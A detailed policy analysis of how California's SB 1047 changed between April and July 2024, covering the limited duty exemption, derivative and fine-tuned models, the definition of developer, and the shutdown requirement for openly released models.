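The coalition led by CalChamber argued in April that all this was unworkable. In a passage that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis quotes, the coalition said the bill placed developers in a "perpetual catch-22", a situation in which each of two steps has to come before the other. The argument has three premises:

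1. To find that a model has no hazardous capability, a developer must test it.
2. To test the model, the developer must train it, at least in a controlled environment.
3. To train the model, the developer must already have made the finding.

If all three hold, nobody can lawfully train a frontier model.

In response to the third premise, the staff said the bill required a developer only to "determine whether it can make" a positive safety determination before training, not to make one. A developer that concluded it could not make one could still train the model, provided it first put the safeguards in place. The staff added that most developers would probably reach that conclusion, given how powerful these models might be. Even without a positive determination, a developer could release a model publicly if it took further precautions and no unreasonable risk remained.

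This reply seems to be a correct reading of the text, and it is enough to defeat the argument. CalChamber described a developer who needed to train a model in a controlled environment in order to test it, which is close to what the bill required such a developer to do.

The first premise is also too strong, because a developer could compare a new model with an exempt one without testing the new one. The premise is closer to true for the most capable models, since no stronger exempt model exists. Wiener himself had said that performance on a single task is hard to predict. Helping someone make a weapon is a single task, so a company training the largest model yet would have had trouble ruling that out before testing the model.

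One provision could have stopped training altogether, because it barred a company from starting while an unreasonable risk of a critical harm remained. As with the finding, the company had to make this judgment before it had a model. CalChamber could have made a better argument from this duty than from the finding, although "unreasonable risk" is a far easier standard to meet than excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability.

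The coalition also objected that a developer had to incorporate "all covered guidance" when making the finding, because it said nobody yet knew which practices and standards would qualify. It wanted the legislature to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to finish its work. The staff said the definition was open-ended on purpose because the field was still changing, but conceded that the language was "arguably overly vague". The amendments of 16 April shortened the list of guidance.

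### From a duty to a permission

The same amendments changed "shall" to "may" at the start of the provision and "require" to "authorize" in the official summary at the head of the bill.

The old wording required every developer of a covered model to decide whether the model qualified for the exemption, though the Senate staff expected most to conclude that it did not. The new wording let developers go straight to the safeguards. They still had to consider the exemption after training, because testing remained compulsory at that stage for any model without one. By June, the certificate that followed those tests had to explain whether the exemption applied, so a developer whose model failed them also had to file its reasons.

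The change of name may have mattered as much to the public argument. "Positive safety determination" sounds like a guarantee that a model is safe, and it is easy to conclude that a bill demanding one before training would forbid most training. "Limited duty exemption" describes the legal effect of the finding and makes clear that it is a way out of other duties. (The old name survived by oversight in one sentence of the April text, on the tests after training, although its definition had gone.)

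The evidence that CalChamber's complaint caused these edits is circumstantial but fairly good. The edits came two weeks after the hearing and changed the exact wording the complaint relied on. After 16 April, the bill's text was enough, without a staff analysis, to show that the third premise of the catch-22 was false.

### Why the Assembly committee abolished the exemption

CalChamber nevertheless repeated the argument to the Assembly in June. Its new letter replaced "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption" and was updated to reflect the 5 June change to "reasonable assurance", but otherwise kept the passage almost word for word. CalChamber still said the bill required developers to make the determination before training.

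This time the argument succeeded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing of 18 June, quotes the passage with approval. The staff found it confusing that developers should assess a model "before it exists", and said CalChamber had explained why this put developers in an impossible position. The staff proposed abolishing the exemption, a result CalChamber is unlikely to have wanted. According to FastDemocracy, the committee reported the bill on 19 June, and the Assembly adopted the amendments the next day.

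The staff's description of the bill in print is less accurate than the Senate's. The staff do not mention that the early assessment had been optional since April, and they describe exempt models as free of every later requirement, although some duties remained. The more serious gap concerns findings based on tests after training, to which the catch-22 does not apply. If the only problem had been that developers could not judge a model before it existed, the committee could have deleted the finding before training and kept the later one.

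The justification for the rest of the deletion depends on the staff's second reason. They wrote that the bill was based on the notion that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so exempting some of these models made little sense. In April, Wiener had justified the threshold differently, treating 10^26 operations as the point at which testing became prudent. On that view, it would be natural to exempt a model that passed the tests.

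The second reason is also hard to reconcile with the staff's remark, in their case for an adjustable threshold, that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". The two positions are consistent if the state, not the developer, decides which models are harmless. But the Division could distinguish models only by the computing used to train them, so it could not exempt a weak model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations while keeping the duties for a strong one trained with the same amount.

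The link between criticism and amendment is unusually well documented here, since the committee quoted CalChamber's criticism when it explained the change. This does not show that the committee was giving CalChamber what it asked for. In the quoted passage, CalChamber complained that developers could not obtain the exemption, but did not ask the legislature to apply the full set of duties to everyone. The amendment did that, and the staff wrote that all developers of covered models would now have to create governance programmes and perform basic risk assessments. CalChamber was still among the bill's opponents at the hearing.

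The amendments removed what was left of the catch-22. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting the duty not to begin training while an unreasonable risk remains. Developers would instead have to take "other reasonable measures" to keep covered models from posing such risks. The outright prohibition now applied to using or releasing a model, by which point the developer would have test results.

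### One model under three texts

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations. A competitor has trained a stronger model using 4 × 10^26 operations, tested it, found nothing dangerous and obtained an exemption for it. The company expects its model to score lower than the competitor's on every common benchmark and to have less general capability.

Under the 16 April text, the planned model is covered because training it takes more than 10^26 operations. The company compares it with the competitor's model, certifies the comparison to the Division and begins training. The company needs no safety protocol or shutdown capability. Before release, it should check whether anyone has discovered a danger in comparable models, since such a discovery could make its exemption unreasonable.

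Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, the company first has to work out what the computing costs. At 70 cents per 10^18 operations, the lower of Jack Clark's two estimates, the run costs $140 million and the model is covered. At 40 cents it would cost $80 million, and the bill would not apply to the company. If the model is covered, the company can still try to use the comparison, but the benchmarks it refers to are gone. The benchmark condition could be read as automatically met, so that only general capability matters, or the shortcut could be read as no longer working. In the second case the company could still argue for an exemption from scratch, citing the competitor's results as evidence.

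The June committee's text drops the exemption. The company still has to determine the cost, and if it is $140 million, all the duties apply regardless of the competitor's clean test results.

| | 16 April | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Yes | Yes, if the computing costs over $100 million | Yes, if the computing costs over $100 million |
| Before training | Certificate explaining the comparison | Certificate explaining the comparison, with no benchmarks specified | Protection against theft, shutdown capability, safety protocol |
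| Testing before release | No specific duty | No specific duty | Assessment of whether the model could cause a critical harm |
| Annual certification | No | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The 20 June text also removes the competitor's exemption. Under the April and early June texts, clean test results released it from most of its duties. Now it must review its protocol and certify compliance every year for as long as the model remains available, and its test results only help to show that it has met the bill's requirements.

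### The dispute over the deletion

Two weeks before the Assembly removed the exemption, Mowshowitz wrote in his post on the 5 June amendments that the clause had done "an excellent job" of preventing false positives, meaning harmless models that the bill would otherwise burden. A developer behind the frontier only had to point out that its model was weaker than one already known to be harmless. He also complained that people had repeatedly misrepresented the clause.

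If the exemption worked as he described, deleting it added compliance work without improving safety. A model that lacks hazardous capabilities cannot cause a critical harm even without a protocol, so any time spent on compliance is wasted. Developers behind the frontier would waste the most time, because they could previously have obtained the exemption before training and never written a protocol.

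Removing the exemption improves safety only through models that would have been exempted by mistake. If one exemption in fifty would have been wrong, the removal puts forty-nine harmless models through the full procedure for each dangerous one. That could still be justified if the danger is mass casualties and the procedure is not burdensome, but it might not be if mistakes are much rarer or the safeguards would not have worked. Nobody had data on the error rate in 2024, because no developer had ever claimed such an exemption.

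There are reasons to think it would not have been negligible. The developer decided for itself whether its model qualified, and qualifying saved it money and time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had told the Senate committee in April that large companies "should not be grading their own homework". It was asking for independent audits of safety protocols, but the objection applies more strongly to the exemption, because a developer that obtained it before training needed no protocol to audit. The comparison route could also exempt models with weak general scores but dangerous specialist knowledge, as described earlier. Legislators could have prevented this without deleting the exemption by requiring developers to compare dangerous abilities directly.

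The committee staff defended the duties as light. They called basic risk assessments the "bare minimum" the public should expect, and said the assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Some evidence supports this for the leading companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. His testimony is little evidence about a company two years behind, which might reasonably skip most of that work if others had already tested stronger models.

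It is uncertain how much such a company would have had to do under the new text. Security measures had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" of the model, so a weak model could have justified weaker measures. The company's protocol might have consisted largely of an argument that the model could not do anything dangerous, supported by a few tests. But the company would still have needed senior staff responsible for compliance, a testing procedure detailed enough for outsiders to repeat, an annual certificate signed by a senior officer, a fee for filing it and, from 2028, an accredited auditor.

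The $100 million condition limited how many companies the deletion affected, since it already excluded the cheaper models that would have relied most on the exemption. But the deletion also made that threshold matter more. In early June, Mowshowitz could say that falling outside the definition saved a developer behind the frontier little more than paperwork. Two weeks later, a company with a weak model would have all of a developer's duties under the bill if its computing cost $101 million, and none if it cost $99 million.

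## Copies and fine-tuned models, and who answered for them

Other people could copy a covered model, fine-tune it or build it into their own software, so the bill had to specify who was responsible for the result. In the spring, the original developer was nearly always responsible for it, as well as for the model it had trained. The June amendments moved responsibility to anyone who did a large amount of further training, and they defined "large" in two different ways within 15 days.

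### Derivative models in the spring texts

The California Legislature's text of 8 April defined a "derivative model" as any AI model derived from another, including every copy of a model, modified or not, and every combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only a model that was "entirely independently trained", so the amount of further training made no difference. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand medical notes would have had a derivative, and so would a company that trained someone else's model for ten times as long as the original developer had.

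The maker of a derivative had few duties of its own. The safety determination, the safety protocol, the tests after training and the annual certification all applied to covered models that were not derivatives. The maker might have had to accept conditions from the original developer, since original developers had to set "reasonable requirements" for those who built on their models.

By contrast, an original developer without an exemption had to account for derivatives both when judging whether training was too risky and when choosing safeguards before release. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April summary of the bill (2024), those safeguards had to address people who misused an existing derivative or used the model to create a harmful one.

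Suppose company A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and trains the model further on its own data, using 10^27 operations, or about nine tenths of the total computing. Under the April text, B's model was still a derivative, so B had almost no duties, while A was responsible for taking reasonable precautions against whatever B's model could do.

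The definition's second weakness was that it referred to a derivative of "another artificial intelligence model" without requiring that other model to be a covered one. A company could therefore have trained a small open-weight model with 10^27 operations and called the result a derivative. The small model's developer would have had no duties because its model was too small, and the company would have had hardly any because its own model was a derivative. A court might have rejected this reading, but the wording allowed it.

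### Complaints from original developers and from challengers

CalChamber's coalition told the Assembly in June that the bill created liability risks for developers for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". This overstated the duty, because the bill required reasonable safeguards and prohibited unreasonable risks, and a developer could meet both standards without blocking every harmful use. But the complaint had force against a definition that set no upper limit on fine-tuning. Although a developer can test the effects of a week of fine-tuning by experts, it cannot usefully test what happens when a stranger spends more on the model than the developer did.

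A second trade association, Chamber of Progress, whose members are technology companies, objected for nearly the opposite reason. In an April letter, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), it argued that the bill gave "special treatment" to the largest incumbents' models and the models built on them. It predicted that this would lead to fewer independently trained "upstart" models and would entrench the companies already at the frontier. It made the same case in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, saying that large companies favoured derivative models and that startups would bear compliance costs that the largest players did not.

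The letter is right that the bill treated derivatives more leniently than new models. A company that wanted a very capable model could build on an existing one and leave most of the duties to the original developer, or train its own and take on all of them. This gave companies some incentive to build on an incumbent's model, but it is harder to see how it favoured incumbents overall. An incumbent that trained a new covered model from scratch had the same duties as a newcomer that did so, and it also had to worry about what its customers made. Most startups would have received the more lenient treatment, since few could afford 10^26 operations and many fine-tune other companies' models.

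The argument is stronger if the definition is read literally. A company that already owned a large model could have kept training it and claimed that each new version was a derivative. A newcomer without a model could have done this only with someone else's published weights. Chamber of Progress does not seem to have had this reading in mind, but it is the one that would have made "special treatment" for incumbents a fair description.

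Its online post also says that developers of non-derivative models had to report any safety incident affecting the model or any derivative of it. In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, the duty covered derivatives only if they were within the developer's "custody, control, or possession", a limit the post leaves out. Developers therefore did not have to monitor copies on other people's machines.

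### The 25 percent rule of 5 June

The definition of derivative model already excluded independently trained models. The 5 June amendments also excluded any model that someone had fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. For company A's model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 3 × 10^25. If company B fine-tuned it with more than that, A was no longer responsible for B's model as a derivative.

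Under the rule, a small model trained with 10^24 operations and then with a further 10^27 would also have counted as non-derivative, because the added training far exceeded the 25 percent threshold. It would have been a covered model if the computing cost more than $100 million.

Mowshowitz had criticised the missing limit in the spring, and in his post on the amendments he called this change a "big very welcome fix", though he disliked the cost condition. The evidence that such criticism led to the rule is circumstantial but reasonable. The rule addressed the criticism directly and appeared about two weeks after Wiener publicly asked for suggestions.

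Mowshowitz also wanted additional pre-training to count as fine-tuning. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of general text. Under the bill, fine-tuning began only after a model had "finished its initial training", so a company that resumed pre-training someone else's model might have argued that it was continuing the initial training. If that argument was accepted, the 25 percent exception would not have applied, and the company's model would have remained a derivative however much computing the company added.

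Another drawback of a percentage is that the person fine-tuning must know how much computing went into the original model. The amendments therefore required developers who let others fine-tune their models to give those users enough information to tell whether they had passed the limit. The simplest way would have been to state the limit, but anyone who learned that it was 5 × 10^25 operations could multiply by four and find that the original had taken 2 × 10^26, which companies do not always want to disclose. A company that offered fine-tuning only on its own servers could have checked each customer's total privately, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

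### Whether the original computing counted

Under the 25 percent rule, a heavily fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative, but it was a covered model only if it "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million. The 5 June text did not make clear whether this total included the operations that someone else had used to train the original model.

Suppose B fine-tunes company A's model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original amount. If the original computing counts, the total is 1.6 × 10^26, so the model is covered (given a high enough price) and B has all the duties. If only the fine-tuning counts, the total is 4 × 10^25 and the model is not covered. In that case no one is responsible for it, because A no longer answers for derivatives and B is still below the threshold.

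The size of this possible gap depends on how much computing the original model took. If only the fine-tuning counts, B's model would not be covered until the fine-tuning exceeded 10^26 operations, but A's responsibility ended once the fine-tuning reached a quarter of the original computing. For an original model just above 10^26 operations, nobody would be responsible for a version fine-tuned with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The gap narrows as the original model gets larger and closes at 4 × 10^26 operations.

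The wording supports both readings. The definition of fine-tuning described it as "training the model with new data", which suggests that fine-tuning is part of a model's training and should be added to the total. However, the bill also counted "additional training" as a "posttraining modification", which suggests that training ends when the original developer stops.

Adding everything up seems the better reading, because it counts all the computing that produced the model, which is what the threshold was for, and it avoids the gap. But it has an awkward result for the cost condition. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, A's training is worth $120 million and B's fine-tuning $40 million. B's model would pass the $100 million test mostly because of A's spending, and B would have a frontier developer's duties after spending only $40 million.

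### The fixed limit of 20 June

The Assembly removed this ambiguity for models built on covered ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) printed the amended text at the end of its analysis for the hearing of 18 June, and it gives covered models a second definition. Besides a model that passed the computing and cost tests, "covered model" now included any model that someone created by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The original computing no longer mattered, provided that the original model was covered. A copy fine-tuned with less remained the original developer's responsibility. (A model fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations met both descriptions, a slip with no practical importance.)

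For some models the percentage and the fixed limit give the same answer, and for the largest they are far apart.

| Computing used for the original | Limit under the 25 percent rule | Fixed limit | Fixed limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 7.5% |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3% |

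For any original model above 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the fixed limit shifted responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner after less extra training. As models grew, fine-tuners would have become developers under the bill with proportionally less extra training. The committee also deleted the duty to inform fine-tuners, which the fixed limit made unnecessary because they only had to count their own operations.

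The origin of the 3 × 10^25 figure is unclear. The 5 June text, which was the version in print at the hearing, contains the 25 percent rule and not the number. The committee's marked-up text replaces the percentage with the number, so the change was evidently new. Yet in its explanation in the same document, the committee describes 3 × 10^25 as an existing condition of SB 1047, criticises it, and presents the power to update it as the committee's own improvement. The committee does not mention replacing a percentage or give a reason for the number. Somebody may have taken 25 percent of the computing power for a model slightly above the threshold and rounded it, but this is only a guess, and we cannot connect the change to any particular critic.

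The fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations had no cost condition. That much computing would cost $30 million at one dollar per 10^18 operations, or $21 million at Jack Clark's estimate of 70 cents. The committee wrote that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train". That is true of a fine-tuned model if the original developer's spending is included. But it could mislead a company planning to spend $30 million of its own into thinking it was exempt, when it would have had all of a developer's duties.

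The next table applies the three texts to four cases. A is the original developer and B is the company that trains the model further. The table assumes that A has no exemption and that computing costs 90 cents per 10^18 operations, so a model's training must use about 1.1 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost condition.

| Case | 8 April | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses 1.2 × 10^26; B fine-tunes with 10^20 | A | A | A |
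| A uses 1.2 × 10^26; B fine-tunes with 4 × 10^25 | A | B if the original computing counts, otherwise nobody | B |
| A uses 10^27; B fine-tunes with 10^26 | A | A | B |
| A uses 10^24; B trains further with 2 × 10^26 | Nobody, read literally | B | B |

One kind of case remained slightly uncertain. Suppose A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and B trains it further with another 5 × 10^25. The fixed limit does not apply, because B has not fine-tuned a *covered* model. B's model is covered only if the two amounts are added together, making 1.3 × 10^26. The new text made adding them easier to defend. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model, so further training of a smaller model was not fine-tuning under the bill and would naturally count as ordinary training.

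### How much a developer can foresee

The committee's staff thought the limit had a serious flaw. They wrote that fine-tuning takes far less computing than initial training, yet the original developer had to guarantee a model's safety while others fine-tuned it with up to "nearly 1/3 the original compute". They doubted that a developer could do this.

They supported the doubt by comparing numbers of tokens, the words or parts of words from which a language model learns. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The staff warned that the leak might not be entirely reliable but thought it was probably about right. OpenAI told customers in a guide that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens.

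According to the leaked figure, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times the 200,000 it takes to begin changing the model's behaviour. For a given model, the computing used in training grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the ratio for computing should be similar. A fine-tuner who stopped just short of 30 percent of GPT-4's training could have used about 3.9 trillion tokens, almost 20 million times the 200,000. Even if the leaked figure were wrong by a factor of ten, a fine-tuner could still have used far more tokens than it takes to begin changing the model's behaviour.

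The comparison shows that the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations has no connection with the point at which a model starts to behave differently. It is weaker evidence about danger, because a hundred examples can teach a model to answer in a company's house style, and nobody needs to regulate that change. The staff's phrase "nearly 1/3" also fits only the smallest covered models, since the limit was 3 percent for an original model trained with 10^27 operations. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", not a guarantee.

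Whether the original developer can foresee the result depends a good deal on what the fine-tuning does. Some fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has, for example by training away its refusals. This can take little compute, and the original developer is well placed to anticipate the result because it can fine-tune the model in the same way and test it. Other fine-tuning teaches a model new things. Someone who uses 2.9 × 10^25 operations to train a model on specialist virology data might give it abilities that no test of the original would have revealed. The staff's doubt seems well founded for this second kind of fine-tuning, which is most likely to occur near the top of the permitted range.

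A single limit marked where the original developer's responsibility ended and the fine-tuner's began, so lowering it would have helped original developers by shifting duties to fine-tuners. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a limit of 10^22 would have given the full duties to anyone who spent $10,000 on fine-tuning a covered model. Legislators could have avoided this trade-off by setting two limits and, for fine-tuning between them, either giving neither party the full duties or having both share them. The committee kept one limit and let the Frontier Model Division change it from 2027, when there might be evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

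### The copying loophole and "covered model derivative"

The committee also found a problem with the old definition of a derivative, which included an "unmodified copy". Derivatives were exempt from most requirements, and the definition did not require the copy to belong to someone other than the model's developer. The staff concluded that a developer could train a model, copy it unaltered onto different hardware, and claim that the bill did not apply to the copy.

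If that reading were correct, much of the bill would have had no effect, because nearly every model in use is a copy. Companies train a model on one set of machines and then copy its weights to many others, which run it for users.

The loophole was probably smaller than the staff suggested. The duties before training applied to the model that the company was about to train, so the company would have needed a protocol and a shutdown capability before there was anything to copy. The duties before release applied to the developer of the "nonderivative version" of the model, and a company remains that developer after making a copy. The 5 June text also ended with an instruction to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which a judge would have considered if a company claimed that copying its model had freed it from these duties. The loophole was still worth closing, because it would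 have given a company's lawyers something to argue about in every case.

The committee closed it by replacing "derivative model" with "covered model derivative" and making developers responsible for covered models and their derivatives alike. The new term had four parts:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
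- a copy combined with other software.

Foley & Lardner (2024) gave clients much the same description of the definition in July. Unlike the old term, the new one applied only to descendants of covered models, so a company could no longer escape by starting from a small model.

Some duties covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. It had to protect these against theft and misuse, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents that affected them. The shutdown requirement therefore did not extend to copies in other people's hands. Other duties also covered derivatives outside the developer's control. Its safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance about them, and it needed reasonable safeguards to prevent them from causing a critical harm. It also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or enable such a harm. These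 broader duties mattered most for an open-weight developer, because it had to judge what others might do with the weights before publishing them.

The committee left people who made small modifications with even less to do than before. It deleted the original developer's duties to set requirements for those building on its model and to tell them about the fine-tuning limit.

The redrafting was not quite complete. According to the committee's summary, a developer could not use a dangerous covered model or derivative commercially or publicly, but the clause itself banned the use only of covered models. It mentioned derivatives only in the ban on making them available to others. A company that ran a fine-tuned copy for its own business could have pointed to this difference, although the copy would presumably have counted as a covered model too, given the computing that went into it. Foley &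 Lardner noted that the ban also did not mention private or non-profit use, which left its effect on companies with in-house models unclear.

### Who counted as a developer

Until 20 June, a "developer" was anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. Because this definition was so broad, the bill excluded outside platforms for machine-learning operations, AI infrastructure platforms, computing clusters, application developers using models from elsewhere, and end users.

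The committee's staff thought that the exclusions created loopholes. They asked whether OpenAI would cease to be a developer if it bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model. Read strictly, the exclusions probably would not have had that effect, because a company that owns a cluster is not itself a cluster. But many of the largest developers also run infrastructure and sell applications, so each could have claimed to belong to an excluded group.

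The exclusion for application developers could also conflict with the 25 percent rule. Suppose a company fine-tuned an open-weight model using half as much computing power as its original training, then sold the result as a legal assistant. The company appeared fully responsible under the 25 percent rule because it had made a new non-derivative model, but it also appeared exempt as an application developer using a model from elsewhere.

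The committee replaced all this with a definition based on training. A developer was now a person who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, which meant using enough computing power either to train the model or to fine-tune an existing covered model. The list of exclusions was no longer necessary, because cloud providers and end users do not ordinarily train covered models. The staff said they wanted to focus on people who could comply.

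The new definition is narrower in a way that the staff do not discuss, because owning a model no longer made anyone a developer. If a startup trained a covered model, sold the weights to an unrelated company and then closed, the buyer would have been a developer under the old definition because it owned the model. Under the new one, the buyer would not have been a developer because it had not done any training, and the only developer would no longer have existed. The bill allowed courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid liability, but only among affiliated companies, so this provision would not have applied to an ordinary sale.

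### What the 3 July text kept

The California Legislature's 3 July text kept these changes. It included the figure of 3 × 10^25 operations in the definitions of both covered model and covered model derivative, and it kept the June definition of developer. The July amendments reduced the original developer's exposure for copies combined with other software. A harm no longer counted if the covered model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.

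The July text did not resolve how to treat successive rounds of fine-tuning, because it referred to fine-tuning a covered model but did not address fine-tuning a derivative. Suppose company B adds 2 × 10^25 operations to A's model, and company C then adds 4 × 10^25 to B's version. C has passed the limit, but it could argue that it had started from a covered model derivative and not from a covered model. The final text that the California Legislature sent to the Governor in September ruled out this argument by including derivatives in the definitions of fine-tuning and developer. It also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. It still had no rule for two companies that each added 2 × 10^25 operations and so exceeded the limit only in combination.

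## The shutdown requirement and openly released models

A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own machines, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot stop copies running on other people's computers. Read literally, the spring text of SB 1047 required developers of covered models without an exemption to be able to stop those copies too. The June amendments removed that duty in two steps, but developers still had to judge in advance what other people might do with a published model.

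### Why a developer cannot recall published weights

To run a language model, a user needs its weights and a program that combines them with numbers representing the user's text. The program for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 has fewer than 300 non-blank lines, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) by Jeremy Howard, head of the research company Answer.AI. A developer could add a line that requires permission from a central server before the model starts, but anyone could delete that line, and the weights would work just as well without it.

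Copies of openly released models also multiply quickly. According to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, people had downloaded Llama 3 more than a million times and had uploaded over 600 derivatives of it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The bill did not cover Llama 3, because no open-weight model had yet used 10^26 operations in training, but a covered model published in the same way would probably have spread as widely.

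The California Legislature's 5 June print of the bill shows the spring definition of "full shutdown" next to its replacement. Under the spring definition, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" was any individual, company or other non-governmental group, so only copies held by governments fell outside the definition. A developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown before training began and until the model qualified for an exemption. A developer that published the weights would have lost that ability, so under this wording nobody could lawfully publish a covered model that lacked an exemption.

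The Senate Judiciary Committee staff's official summary in April encouraged this reading. The staff called the capability a "kill switch" that worked on "all computers and storage devices", without specifying whose devices.

### The objections from April to June

The AI Alliance is a group of technology companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI development. Its backers include Meta and IBM, according to Transformer. The Alliance objected that developers have no control over a model once a third party has downloaded it, and that the bill did not explain how a shutdown could work in that situation. It thought the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

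An exemption would have removed the problem, but the Alliance doubted that many models could get one, for two reasons. The first, that developers had to decide before training whether they qualified, no longer applied after 16 April. The second, stronger reason was that a model counted as hazardous if outside experts could bring out a dangerous ability by modifying it. The Alliance wrote that such modifications "could introduce almost anything". This overstates the risk, since fine-tuning cannot give a very weak model expert knowledge of weapons, but a developer of one of the largest models yet trained would have found it hard to show what modifications could not add.

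The Alliance asked for three changes: an exemption that open-source developers could realistically obtain, duties limited to what a developer controls, and specific exceptions for open source throughout the bill. In June the Legislature limited the shutdown duty and a few others to what a developer controls. It abolished the exemption instead of making it easier to obtain, and it did not add general exceptions for open source.

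Howard's submission to the bill's authors on 29 April, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), mentions "mandatory shutdowns" only in a list of burdens that open-source developers might lack the resources to meet. He mainly argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a word processor, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm.

In June, Howard added that it made little sense to require a shutdown capability before training, because weights are numbers that do nothing until someone runs them. He made an exception for cases where a company connects a half-trained model to outside systems, for example to evaluate it. He would have covered those cases by regulating every deployment, including internal ones. Howard is right that a training run with no outside connections poses little immediate danger, but requiring a company to be able to stop one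 also adds very little burden, because the company already controls the machines. The conflict with open release came from the copies that the company did not control.

The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes CalChamber's coalition as saying that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder to publish models. The coalition wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The bill did not say that the capability had to be inside the model, but a developer that had to stop copies on other people's computers would have had few other places to put it.

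### Wiener's account of what the bill meant

In his open letter of 20 May, Wiener wrote that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the original developer's possession. He said his team had "deliberately crafted" it so that open-source developers could comply, and that it was friendlier to them than to closed developers because it stopped applying once they released a model.

The text at the time did not contain that limit. The drafters may have written "a person" to cover both developers and operators of computing clusters, since both needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and may have intended each to stop only what ran on its own machines. The 5 June amendment fits this explanation because it replaced "a person" with those two groups.

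Wiener repeated his account on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to a startup accelerator and a venture capital firm. He wrote that the limit "was always my intent" and that the bill had never required anything else, but that he had amended it to make this "crystal clear". He had described the limit in public before the amendment, so his claim about intent is credible. His claim about the old text is much weaker, because the open-source critics had read it correctly.

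There is strong evidence that their criticism caused the change. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Wiener had promised new language on shutdown and fine-tuning to meet open-source concerns. TIME cites a later interview in which he said he had amended the bill in response to those concerns.

### The licence exception of 5 June

The new definition covered copies on machines in the custody, control or possession of a "nonderivative model developer" or a computing-cluster operator, including machines that someone else provided remotely by agreement. It therefore excluded copies on a stranger's home computer. It still covered a stranger's copy on a rented cluster, because it did not limit each developer's or operator's duty to the copies on its own machines.

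The definition of a full shutdown made an exception for covered models that people had access to under a licence that "was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not negotiated separately. The exception therefore applied if anyone who accepted the standard terms could have the model. Most open releases work this way, so the original developer would not have had to be able to shut down a copy that a stranger had downloaded and was running on a rented cluster.

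CalChamber called the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient". As the committee quotes it, CalChamber also misquoted the exception, referring to a licence "not created by the licensor", which would describe a quite different arrangement. MultiState, which had no stake in the dispute, ended its quotation at "discretionary basis" and so left out the condition about negotiation.

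Some of the difficulty remains even after a careful reading:

- A company might publish weights under standard terms but approve each download, or require very large businesses to ask for permission. It is unclear whether such a licence is "discretionary" for everyone, for some users or for nobody.
- Many companies sell access to closed models under standard terms that any customer can accept online. Read literally, the exception could have freed these models from the shutdown duty, although the companies can easily turn them off.
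- The exception referred to a "covered model" and not to a particular copy. A company that had published its weights could have argued that it no longer needed to be able to stop the copies on its own servers.

A court would probably have rejected the last two arguments, since accepting them would have defeated the purpose of the duty. They still support CalChamber's complaint about the drafting. In the same analysis, CalChamber acknowledges that the amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community".

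### The committee's answer

The Assembly committee's staff agreed that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. Their amendments deleted the licence exception and listed what a full shutdown could stop: a training run for a covered model, the model itself, and every derivative "controlled by a developer".

An exact copy counted as a derivative, so the third item dealt with both altered and unaltered published copies. The staff said a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model instead of the model itself. They assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The committee also reserved one of the five seats on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division for a member of the open-source community.

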